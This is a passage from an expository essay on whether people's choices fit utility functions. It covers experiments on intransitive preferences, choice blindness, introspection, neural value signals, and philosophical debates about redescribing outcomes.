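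Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected in advance. They adjusted Tversky's prizes for inflation and added two sets of gambles, one with cash prizes and equal average winnings, the other with prizes such as film rentals and coffee. The students chose from each pair 20 times. A student's choices on a set broke the triangle inequality in 18 of 54 cases. Only two of these violations were statistically significant, both from the same student, and we would expect two or three by chance.

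The test was strong enough to detect Tversky's pattern. Someone who followed his rule without mistakes would reach a total of 3 for at least one set of three gambles, above the limit of 2. Weaker tendencies to cycle would be harder to detect.

These results remove much of the evidence for stable cycles, but they don't show what the students' rankings depended on. Jim's adviser had a timetable that explained her choices, but nobody has found anything similar for the students. The mixture model shows only that some set of changing rankings could have produced the percentages, which is much less informative than an explanation that predicts what a student will choose next.

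Passing the test doesn't prove that someone is transitive either. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, describes a person who answers all three questions 100 times. On 66 occasions he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the other 34 he has the opposite preferences. His preferences form a cycle every time, but his proportions add up to 0.66 + 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.98, so he satisfies the triangle inequality.

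Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but thinks researchers should look at which answers people give together as well as the percentages. If the three questions come close together, Jim's adviser should rank the places consistently that day, while Birnbaum's imaginary chooser will produce another cycle. Tversky's surviving data don't show which answers his participants gave together.

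Birnbaum also doubts the assumption in Regenwetter's test that people's answers to repeated questions are independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum’s (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, replied that his evidence came from unreliable tests. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's experiment and found many people who violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way his theory predicts. As with Jim's adviser, those violations could still come from a mixture of rankings.

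### Cycles that people repeat

*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) reports cycles that are harder to explain by changes in the chooser's ranking. The study started from a mathematical puzzle about options that beat each other in a circle. A broker could face such a circle if she earns a bonus whenever the portfolio she picks makes more money than the alternative.

- The safe portfolio always makes $3 million.
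- The good bet makes $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- The long shot makes $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

The good bet beats the safe portfolio two-thirds of the time, and the safe portfolio beats the long shot two-thirds of the time. But the long shot beats the good bet five times out of nine. It wins whenever it makes $5 million, and also when it makes $2 million and the good bet makes only $1 million, so its chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The broker should therefore choose in a cycle. Her preferences are coherent if we describe the outcomes as "bonus" and "no bonus", because she always takes the better chance of a bonus.

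Butler and Pogrebna used the puzzle to design lotteries for 100 students at the University of Warwick, who received whatever their chosen lottery paid and no bonus for beating the alternative. Each lottery had three equally likely outcomes. This set produced the most cycles:

| Lottery | Possible winnings | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15 or £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10 or £10 | £10.00 |
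| Z | £27, £5 or £5 | £12.33 |

Students chose Y over X 71.5% of the time, Z over Y 64.5%, and X over Z 73%. As proportions, these add up to 2.09, slightly above 2, the maximum for a mixture of rankings. With 100 students, such a small excess could be due to chance.

The repeated answers are better evidence. Every student answered the three questions twice, with other tasks in between. The first time, 59 of them chose in a cycle, and 26 of those made the same choices the second time. If each student had instead drawn a transitive ranking at random for every choice, the probability of a particular cycle would be at most (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the probability of the same cycle twice would be at most 9%. We would then expect no more than about nine students to repeat a cycle.

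Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the cycles either. Butler and Pogrebna designed ten sets of lotteries to produce cycles. On those sets, the students who changed fewer answers between the two occasions averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the others averaged 4.6. A control set that resembled the lotteries in older experiments produced cycles only 6% of the time.

The students also ranked all three lotteries together. When the choice was between Y and Z alone, they chose Y 35.5% of the time, but 48.5% ranked Y first when X was also available. That violates regularity, because adding X made Y more popular. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on the £27 prize when they compare Z with a guaranteed £10, but pay more attention to the chances of winning when they can also see X.

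Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, checked these results with a model in which each person has fixed preferences, which may be cyclic, and sometimes answers by mistake. Because the students answered every question twice, he could estimate how often they made mistakes. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, and estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had truly cyclic preferences in those sets. Across all 11 sets, he estimated that an average of 18% had preferences that cycled in one particular direction.

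The 51% estimate is for the lotteries in the table, which the model fits poorly. Only 39 students showed the main cycle on the second occasion, down from 59 on the first. Between the two occasions, the students had ranked the three lotteries together, which forced them to order the options consistently and may have changed their preferences. The model fits the other two sets much better.

Most of the cycles also went in the opposite direction from the broker's. Birnbaum concludes that the students weren't simply choosing the lottery most likely to win, and that their choices better fit a desire to avoid regret. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, responds that the reanalysis generally supports the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna hadn't committed to a direction for the cycles.

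Birnbaum believes that students always saw the lotteries' outcomes in the same positions on the screen, so they may have compared £15 with £27, £15 with £5, and £3 with £5. It would help to rearrange the outcomes, which would change these comparisons but not the lotteries. If the cycles then reversed, people were comparing the lotteries column by column, and no fixed utilities for X, Y and Z could describe their choices.

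### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a more extreme example in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings, and then he must either leave the dial where it was or advance it by one step and receive $10,000. Outside these trials, he can never turn it back down.

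He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he would rather have the money. After 1,000 weeks he'll have $10 million, but he'll be in such pain that he would gladly return it all to go back to setting 0.

His choices follow the same rule as those of Tversky's employer. He cares more about severe pain than about money, but ignores differences in pain that he can't feel and takes the $10,000. He prefers setting 1 with its payment to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his strict preferences form a cycle. Luce's threshold can't represent this, because it allows intransitive indifference but not cycles of strict preference.

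We can still write down a utility function that subtracts something for pain at every setting. Suppose each $10,000 adds 1 unit to his utility and the pain at setting k subtracts k²/500 units.

| Setting | Money received | Value of money | Cost of pain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | $1 million | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 500 | $5 million | 500 | 500 | 0 |
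| 1,000 | $10 million | 1,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

With these numbers he should stop at 250. The next step would bring him another $10,000, but the extra pain, even though he couldn't feel it, would be as bad for him as losing $10,020 (1.002 units).

This function doesn't describe what he does, since he doesn't stop at 250. Different numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because if every step raised his utility, setting 1,000 would have higher utility than setting 0. So under any utility function that ranks 0 above 1,000, at least one of his weekly choices is a mistake.

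Quinn himself thought that the man's preferences could be intransitive without being irrational. In his view, the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he'll want to take one more step when he gets there.

Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore defended transitivity in 2006, arguing that it is contradictory to suppose that no step ever makes things perceptibly worse when all the steps together do. Someone might detect a difference indirectly, as the coffee drinker example shows. The man may be unable to tell setting 250 from setting 251, but only one of them may feel different from setting 230. They also considered a version in which he can sometimes feel a step but thinks it too small to matter. They compared this to treating similar options as if they were the same, and argued that a rational person would revise his preferences once he saw where they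 led.

In 2012, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman suggested instead that the man has a vague goal, such as living without serious pain. No single step ruins his chances of achieving it, but enough steps will. He therefore has to stop somewhere, although there may be no particular setting at which he must stop. On this account, a utility function with a peak at exactly 250 is more precise than his goal.

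The man could learn more about his preferences by choosing between widely spaced settings before he starts. He might prefer setting 200 with $2 million to both setting 0 with nothing and setting 400 with $4 million. A utility function could describe those choices and give him a reason to reject some of his weekly choices. But functions with peaks at 230, 250 and 270 might fit the widely spaced choices equally well, and where he should stop would depend on which function he used.

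He could also rate the pain at different settings in random order, without seeing the dial. His average rating must rise between some neighbouring settings, because it is much higher at 1,000 than at 0. With enough ratings he could estimate how much pain each step adds, even where he can't feel the difference. He would still have to decide how much money would make up for that pain, and he may have only a rough idea.

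## Stockings, card decks and juice: preferences without conscious access

The self-torturer knows what he cares about, even though he can't feel every step. People may also notice something without knowing that it affected their choice. A shopper might choose a pair of stockings because it lies at the right-hand end of a table, where she can see it is, and then say that she liked the knit. A utility function that includes position would fit her choice better than her own account, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for her to follow a function whose terms she can't report.

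The claim that a person has a utility function could mean three things. The weakest is *representation*, which requires only that some utility function fits the choices she has made. *Prediction* is stronger, and requires the function to fit her later choices too, after the options or the setting have changed. The strongest is *mechanism*, which requires something inside her to carry the values and cause her choices. None of these requires conscious access. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only representation, because it proves that a function exists but doesn't describe how anyone chooses.

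### The billiard player

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage used expected utility to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Their explanation needed a utility curve that bends in different directions at different levels of wealth. They expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance.

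They answered with the example of an expert billiard player. Complicated formulas could give the best shots from the angles, the spin and the positions of the balls. An analyst could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knew these formulas and could solve them instantly. The player doesn't need to know them. He only has to arrive at roughly the same shots, and he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't.

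Friedman and Savage likewise claimed only that people choose *as if* they compared expected utilities. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, quotes their view that the claim's validity depends "solely on whether it yields sufficiently accurate predictions" about the decisions in question. In their view, it doesn't matter whether people say they make the calculations or whether psychologists can find any sign of them. This defends using expected utility to represent and predict choices, and leaves open how people make them.

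The usual objection is that a formula can fit behaviour without explaining it. Two billiard players might make identical shots on their usual table, one by calculating the angles and the other from years of practice. If the owner fits new cushions that bounce less, the first player needs to change only one number, while the second will miss until he has practised again. The formulas fitted both players equally well beforehand, so an analyst who ignored how they chose their shots couldn't have known which one would start missing. Friedman and Savage could reply that they promised accurate predictions only for a particular class of decisions, but the analyst would then need a way to tell which decisions belong to that class.

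An experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Starmer also describes, shows how a utility function that fits one set of choices can fail on another. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22% took the certain option. An analyst who had fitted a utility function over the number of survivors to the first group's choices would have predicted the second group's choices badly.

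The billiard player also gets feedback that most choosers lack, because he sees every shot he misses. Someone buying stockings rarely finds out whether another pair would have been just as good. Feedback may make people's choices more consistent. Starmer cites evidence that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but that the gap shrinks when they take part in repeated auctions.

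### Four identical pairs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe trying to influence people's judgements of clothing by changing how it smelled. That didn't work, but they noticed that the clothing's position on the table affected the judgements. In one version, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) reported that, from left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people. If position made no difference, a spread at least this uneven would occur between one and two times in a hundred.

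Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. Most talked about the knit, sheerness or workmanship. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, often with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman".

Each person chose only once, from a single menu, so any utility function that ranks the chosen pair highest trivially represents that choice. We could say that the people who chose the right-hand pair had a hidden preference for things on the right, and the data would be consistent with that.

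Prediction is a better test. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have carried over a shopping habit of holding off on the first items they see and favouring later ones. Most people presumably looked at the stockings from left to right, so they saw the right-hand pair last. An experimenter could ask some people to start from the right instead. If they then favoured the left-hand pair, a utility function with a term for "seen last" would have predicted their choice correctly, unlike one with a term for "right".

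Even a function that makes the right prediction may not describe anything the shopper wants. Position could have affected her in at least three ways. She might care about the position itself. She might care only about quality, and position might have made the right-hand pair look or feel better to her. Or she might have seen no difference and settled on the last pair because she had to choose something.

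To find out, the experimenter could offer her ten cents to take the left-hand pair home instead, then tell her that all four pairs are identical and repeat the offer if she refused. Suppose any real advantage she sees in the right-hand pair is worth more than ten cents to her.

| Why she chose the right-hand pair | Response to the first offer | Response after learning the pairs are identical |
|---|---|---|
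| She needed a way to break a tie | Accepts | No second offer needed |
| Its position made it seem better quality | Refuses | Accepts |
| She cares about its position | Refuses | Refuses |

I would call only the last of these a hidden preference for position.

 The offers work because a preference should survive learning the facts, while a mistake about quality should not.

The people in the study had also answered a question about quality, and the correct answer was that the pairs were the same. Caring about position could not make "the right-hand pair" a correct answer. Other studies also make a fixed taste for the right look less likely. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, begins with a disagreement over whether people choosing from a row of identical things favour the right or the middle. One of its studies looked at diners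 taking chopsticks from three bins in a campus cafeteria. A right-handed diner might find one bin easier to reach, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

### Where people's reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain their choices, they often rely on general ideas about what usually causes such choices. Good workmanship is a plausible reason to like stockings and their position isn't, so people mention workmanship. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

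Another of their studies supports this more directly. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out were shown the description afterwards and predicted almost the same effect. Those who read it in context seem to have known no more about its influence than they could have guessed.

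In a third study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for answering "Tide". They said it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them.

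People may sometimes be able to tell why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might give better answers if asked during a choice rather than a minute later.

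The shopper might be partly right about the knit. If position made the last pair feel softer, she did choose it for its softness but was mistaken about why it felt softer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection.

According to *Telling Just What We Know*, sceptics about introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Someone could be aware of comparing the stockings but not of what biased the comparison.

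In some choices, people are much better at reporting what influenced them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, found that people choosing between options with several features could report fairly accurately how heavily they had weighed each feature.

### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed people the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

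Participants noticed the swap immediately on about 13% of these trials. Counting those who later claimed to have suspected something, the researchers put the total at no more than 26%. On the other trials, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

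Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*, and it also happens with food. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket customers to choose between two jams and then taste their choice again. The jars had a compartment at each end, so an experimenter could turn one over and serve the jam the customer had rejected. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps, even though some pairs were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

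In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no existing research programme was continuing. The method has a clear advantage over the stocking study because the experimenter knows which face the man chose, and therefore knows that earrings weren't the reason.

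The man's original choice may still have reflected a real preference. He may have responded to something in the face he chose and then forgotten it, or trusted the experimenter more than his memory. An experimenter could test this by showing him the pair repeatedly without asking for reasons. If he usually chooses the original face, he has a stable preference that his explanation did not reveal.

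But explaining a choice might change what a person chooses next. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again after a swap and found that they had become more likely to choose the face they had first rejected. An observer who wants to know what someone's choices depend on should therefore test the choices before asking for explanations.

### Four decks of cards

People can also seem unaware of what guides their choices because the experimenter hasn't asked the right questions. Whether this happened in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1997) is the main dispute about the study.

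Participants started with $2,000 in play money and turned over cards from four decks. Every card won something, but some also carried a fine.

| Decks | Win per card | Fines per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

After 20 cards, and then after every ten more, the experimenter asked participants to say everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. The researchers also measured participants' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

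Bechara and colleagues report that the ten healthy participants started to favour the good decks, and to sweat more when about to reach for a bad one, before they could express even a hunch about which decks were risky. Most had a hunch by about the fiftieth card. Seven eventually figured out how the game worked, and the other three chose well without being able to explain it. The researchers concluded that emotional signals from the body, which they call *somatic markers*, can guide people towards good choices before they consciously know which choices are good.

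Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game and gave a separate group much more specific questions. Participants had to rate each deck, estimate how much it would win or lose on average, and say which one they would pick if they could use only one from then on. These questions revealed useful knowledge much earlier than the original ones had. Participants reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Stocco and Fum (2007) note that participants with more of this knowledge also tended to play better.

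Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland hadn't tested patients with brain damage or measured skin responses. They also argued that somatic markers could affect how people get from knowledge to action, whether or not people are conscious of the process. Researchers who later combined specific questions with skin measurements found that most people knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before people knew that much, their skin responses ahead of a choice didn't differ between good and bad decks. Responses after a loss were stronger for the bad decks even then, but only among people who later showed this knowledge.

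So the healthy participants' choices are weak evidence for unconscious guidance. "Tell me all you know" is hard to answer in the middle of a game, and someone with a rough idea that deck B is bad might not think it worth mentioning. Specific questions could also have prompted people to work out the answers sooner, which is a reason to compare both what the two groups said and how well they played.

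Even if the original interpretation were right, the element hidden from participants would be their own beliefs about the decks, not a preference. Everyone presumably wanted to win money and could have said so. An observer who saw someone avoid deck B and inferred that they disliked it would predict the wrong choice once the experimenter removed the fines.

Bechara and colleagues also tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. Three of them correctly explained which decks were better but continued to choose badly. A utility function based on those explanations would have predicted their choices poorly.

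These patients apparently did prefer winning money to losing it, but had trouble changing their minds about a deck. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005. In the original game, the bad decks start with several large wins, so players have to abandon a good first impression. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with similar damage played about as well as healthy people.

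### What is a drop of juice worth?

The stocking and card experiments don't show whether anything inside a person represents values and causes choices. The best evidence on that comes from monkeys. They can't report their reasons, but experimenters can record from single cells in their brains.

In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to the monkey, and the researchers can express every offer on the same scale.

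They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Some cells fired more when more of a particular juice was offered. Others responded to which juice the monkey chose. A third group responded to the value of the chosen juice, and would fire at about the same rate for one drop of grape as for three drops of apple. These cells can't be tracking volume alone or taste alone, because both differ between the two options.

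The firing also didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so a value signal of this kind wouldn't explain why people favour the right-hand stockings. In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that a cell's response to one juice generally didn't depend on which other juice was available, either. We would expect this if each option had its own value, and animals that compared such values would choose transitively.

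Recordings can't show that these signals cause choices, because the signals might only reflect a decision the monkey makes elsewhere in its brain. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues therefore passed small electric currents through the area while monkeys chose (*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, 2020).

Their prediction relied on an earlier finding that these cells adjust to the range of values on offer. If the best grape offer in a session is worth 10 units and the best apple offer is worth 4, the cells for each juice use roughly their full range of firing rates to represent those values. If a weak current then raises firing in both groups by a tenth of that range, the grape offer will seem worth 1 unit more and the apple offer only 0.4 units more, so a monkey that was undecided should now choose grape. If apple had the wider range of values, the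 same current should favour apple.

Weak currents shifted the monkeys' choices in the predicted direction. Stronger currents made their choices more erratic, which suggests that they disrupted the comparison, though this result would fit many accounts of what the area does. The shift under weak currents is harder to explain without something like a value signal, because its direction depended on the range of offers. Still, an electrode affects many cells at once, so the experiment can't show that the value cells alone were responsible.

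### The case against values in the brain

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue against this interpretation in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). Researchers calculate a juice's value from the monkey's choices, so any brain activity related to choice will tend to be related to value too. A cell that fires more for a better offer might reflect attention or arousal. Hayden and Niv also point out that people and animals can often choose by simple rules that don't assign a value to each option, such as Tversky's rule of choosing the larger prize when the odds are close.

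An alternative proposal is that animals learn directly what to do. A monkey that has chosen many times between one drop of grape juice and two of apple could have learned to take the grape without storing a value for either. An outsider could still write down a utility function that fitted its choices, much as mathematical formulas can describe the shots of a billiard player who learned by practice.

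Offering new pairs of juices might help to separate these accounts. A monkey that has chosen between grape and apple, and between apple and cherry, should be able to choose between grape and cherry at the first attempt if it stores a value for each juice. If it has learned only what to do with each pair, it should need practice with the new pair first. The test wouldn't be decisive, because an animal could generalise from familiar pairs to similar ones without using values.

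Later rodent studies, like earlier ones, have given mixed results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) found that rats still chose normally between foods when the researchers switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that doing the same in mice made their choices between juices more variable.

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) offers a possible reason for such disagreements. An animal could use values to choose between options now, or to learn by comparing what it expected with what it got. The experiment gave rats a task that separated these two uses. Recordings from orbitofrontal cells and the effects of disrupting them both suggested that the rats used these values for learning, and chose using some other part of the brain.

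Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024), in *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*, followed individual cells in mice for up to 40 weeks and found that most continued to represent the same aspect of the choice. This also fits the idea of a lasting decision circuit and makes it less likely that the signals are a temporary product of learning the task, but it doesn't show whether they cause the choices.

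The evidence for a mechanism is therefore strongest for monkeys making a few well-practised choices between juices. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a shopper has a utility function in her head that covers knit, price and position.

### Is a preference a mental state?

Even if neuroscientists agreed about the juice experiments, philosophers and economists could still disagree about what "preference" means. On the *mentalistic* reading, to prefer tea to coffee is to be in a state of mind, such as judging that tea would be better, all things considered. On the *behavioural* reading, it is just to choose tea over coffee, or to be disposed to.

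Thoma (2021) tests the two readings on an everyday example in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. He knows she isn't indifferent, because she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted. His explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

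The flatmate could also model her choices with a utility function, but "coffee" and "tea" would be too coarse as options. He would have to include the caffeine, the meeting, how good that particular tea is, whether she is using the last tea bag, and anything else that might affect her choice. Her preferences in the model would then be between detailed descriptions of entire mornings.

Many philosophers favour the mentalistic reading because they want preferences to explain choices. If preferring tea just means choosing tea, then saying that someone chose tea because she preferred it explains nothing. Thoma grants that we want such explanations but denies that detailed preferences provide them. We can make sense of the choice by citing the person's wish to stay calm and her belief that tea would help. Adding that she preferred one long description of a morning to another explains very little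 more. Thoma also doubts that people usually form an overall attitude to each detailed outcome. They may weigh several simple wants and go straight to a choice.

She thinks the behavioural reading needs fewer assumptions. It applies to habits and impulses as well as careful decisions, and to rats and pigeons as well as people. The detailed pattern of choices can help us work out which simpler wants lie behind it. If she chooses tea every day she has a meeting and coffee on most other days, the flatmate has evidence that the meetings matter, whatever he thinks preferences are.

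Mentalists disagree about what must be in an agent's mind for it to have a preference. Dietrich and List hold that a preference counts as a mental state if it plays the role of a desire in explaining what someone does. The mentalistic reading could then apply to any agent that a decision model describes well, including an animal. Thoma replies that the detailed preferences in these models don't play that role. Others, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, think a preference is an overall comparison of the alternatives that the agent has made and can be aware of. On that view, most people have far fewer preferences than a utility function would suggest.

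The juice experiments give mentalists some support, since a cell that responds to both the type and amount of juice looks like part of an overall evaluation. But a juice offer has only a couple of features, and nobody has shown that the brain makes a similar evaluation when a choice involves tea, a meeting and the last tea bag.

Which reading we use matters in practice when someone else chooses the stockings. Suppose the shopper picks the right-hand pair only to break ties, and she sends a friend to buy stockings for her. On the behavioural reading, a utility function with a small term for position correctly describes what she would have chosen. But the friend has no reason to walk to the far end of the table, because the shopper would be just as happy with the nearest pair.

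## The dinner guest and the traveller: when may outcomes be redescribed?

Thoma's flatmate chose coffee one morning and tea the next. A single utility function can fit both choices only if the description of her options includes her meeting, which was no secret. In the cases that philosophers argue about most, everyone can likewise see all the facts, and the dispute is over which of them belong in the description of an outcome. *Redescription* means splitting one outcome into several so that choices that seemed to conflict no longer do. It can show that a sensible person is coherent, but without some limit it can make anyone count as coherent.

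### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest sees one apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

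The dinner guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she has chosen each option over the other when both were available. We can remove the violation by distinguishing taking the last apple from taking an apple and leaving another. Suppose the first has utility 0 for her, the second has 2, and taking nothing has 1. Both choices then give her the highest utility available.

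Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the same choices without adding an outcome. They list the options that good manners forbid on each menu. Here the list has one entry, taking the apple when it is the only one. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, and she takes the best option that isn't forbidden.

The two explanations predict different choices when the apple becomes more tempting. A guest who merely dislikes taking the last apple might take it if she had missed lunch, while a guest who treats it as forbidden would still refuse. Either explanation also needs evidence besides the choices it was meant to explain, such as whether she also leaves the last potato. Otherwise, an observer could explain any choices by assuming that the guest treats every option she turned down as forbidden.

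In Sen's second example, an extra option changes someone's choice for a different reason. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He would learn something about his host from the offer of cocaine, much as a shopper can learn something about a product from a decoy. If a neighbour had already told him about the cocaine, he should have stayed at home even when the host mentioned only tea. The second apple matters to the dinner guest because it changes what she leaves for everyone else, not because she learns anything from it.

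### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome's best-known example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), is a cycle of three choices. In the version given in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024), Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Going to Rome instead of the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, because it is a cultured thing to do.

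No utility function over just these three outcomes can fit his cycle. But suppose we split staying at home according to what Maurice turned down, and give the four outcomes these utilities:

- home, having turned down Rome: 4
- Rome: 3
- mountaineering: 2
- home, having turned down mountaineering: 1

| Offer | Utilities | What he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | 4 or 3 | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | 3 or 2 | Rome |
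| Mountaineering or home | 2 or 1 | Mountaineering |

The cycle has disappeared, because home now appears at both ends of a single ranking.

Four numbers can easily fit three choices, so a better test is to offer Maurice all three holidays at once. Staying at home would then mean turning down mountaineering. If his explanation is right, that would be cowardly and have utility 1, so he should go to Rome. Adding mountaineering to an offer of home or Rome would therefore change his choice from home to Rome, even though he doesn't go mountaineering. If he stayed at home instead, we would have reason to doubt his explanation.

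Someone else could make the same three choices for a different reason. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she is homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. For her, we should split Rome into two outcomes instead of home. If all three options were available, knowing she could have stayed at home would spoil Rome for her, so she should go mountaineering. Maurice and Mauricette make the same choices between pairs, but their explanations predict different choices from the full list.

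### If every difference counts

Broome saw that redescription could go too far. Filipović illustrates this with an investor named Herb, whose only aim is a higher return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. No view he holds about the companies explains these preferences. He just hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault.

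We can redescribe Herb's options as we did Maurice's. He then ranks "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first, followed by Renault, Volkswagen and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". The same method works on any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can separate "A when the alternative is B" from "A when the alternative is C". Transitivity then rules out nothing, which is the *triviality objection* to redescription. A similar method can represent any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

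The objection matters most to people who think rational preference requires only consistency. Philosophers trace this view to David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. On the *moderate Humean* view, no single preference is irrational, but some combinations are. If we can always redescribe the outcomes until the combination looks consistent, a moderate Humean can't call anyone's preferences irrational.

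Describing options in too much detail also makes it impossible to recognise a consistent person. Baumann imagines Fred, who is choosing between pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Fred likes saltimbocca best and pizza least. He barely notices a difference of $2, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. But $4 matters to him, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca, which completes a cycle. If we describe each meal together with what Fred compares it to, as in "spaghetti, compared with pizza", his three choices involve six different options that each appear only once, so they cannot form a cycle. But his choices would be just as unconnected under this description if he had preferred saltimbocca to pizza, which would have been consistent.

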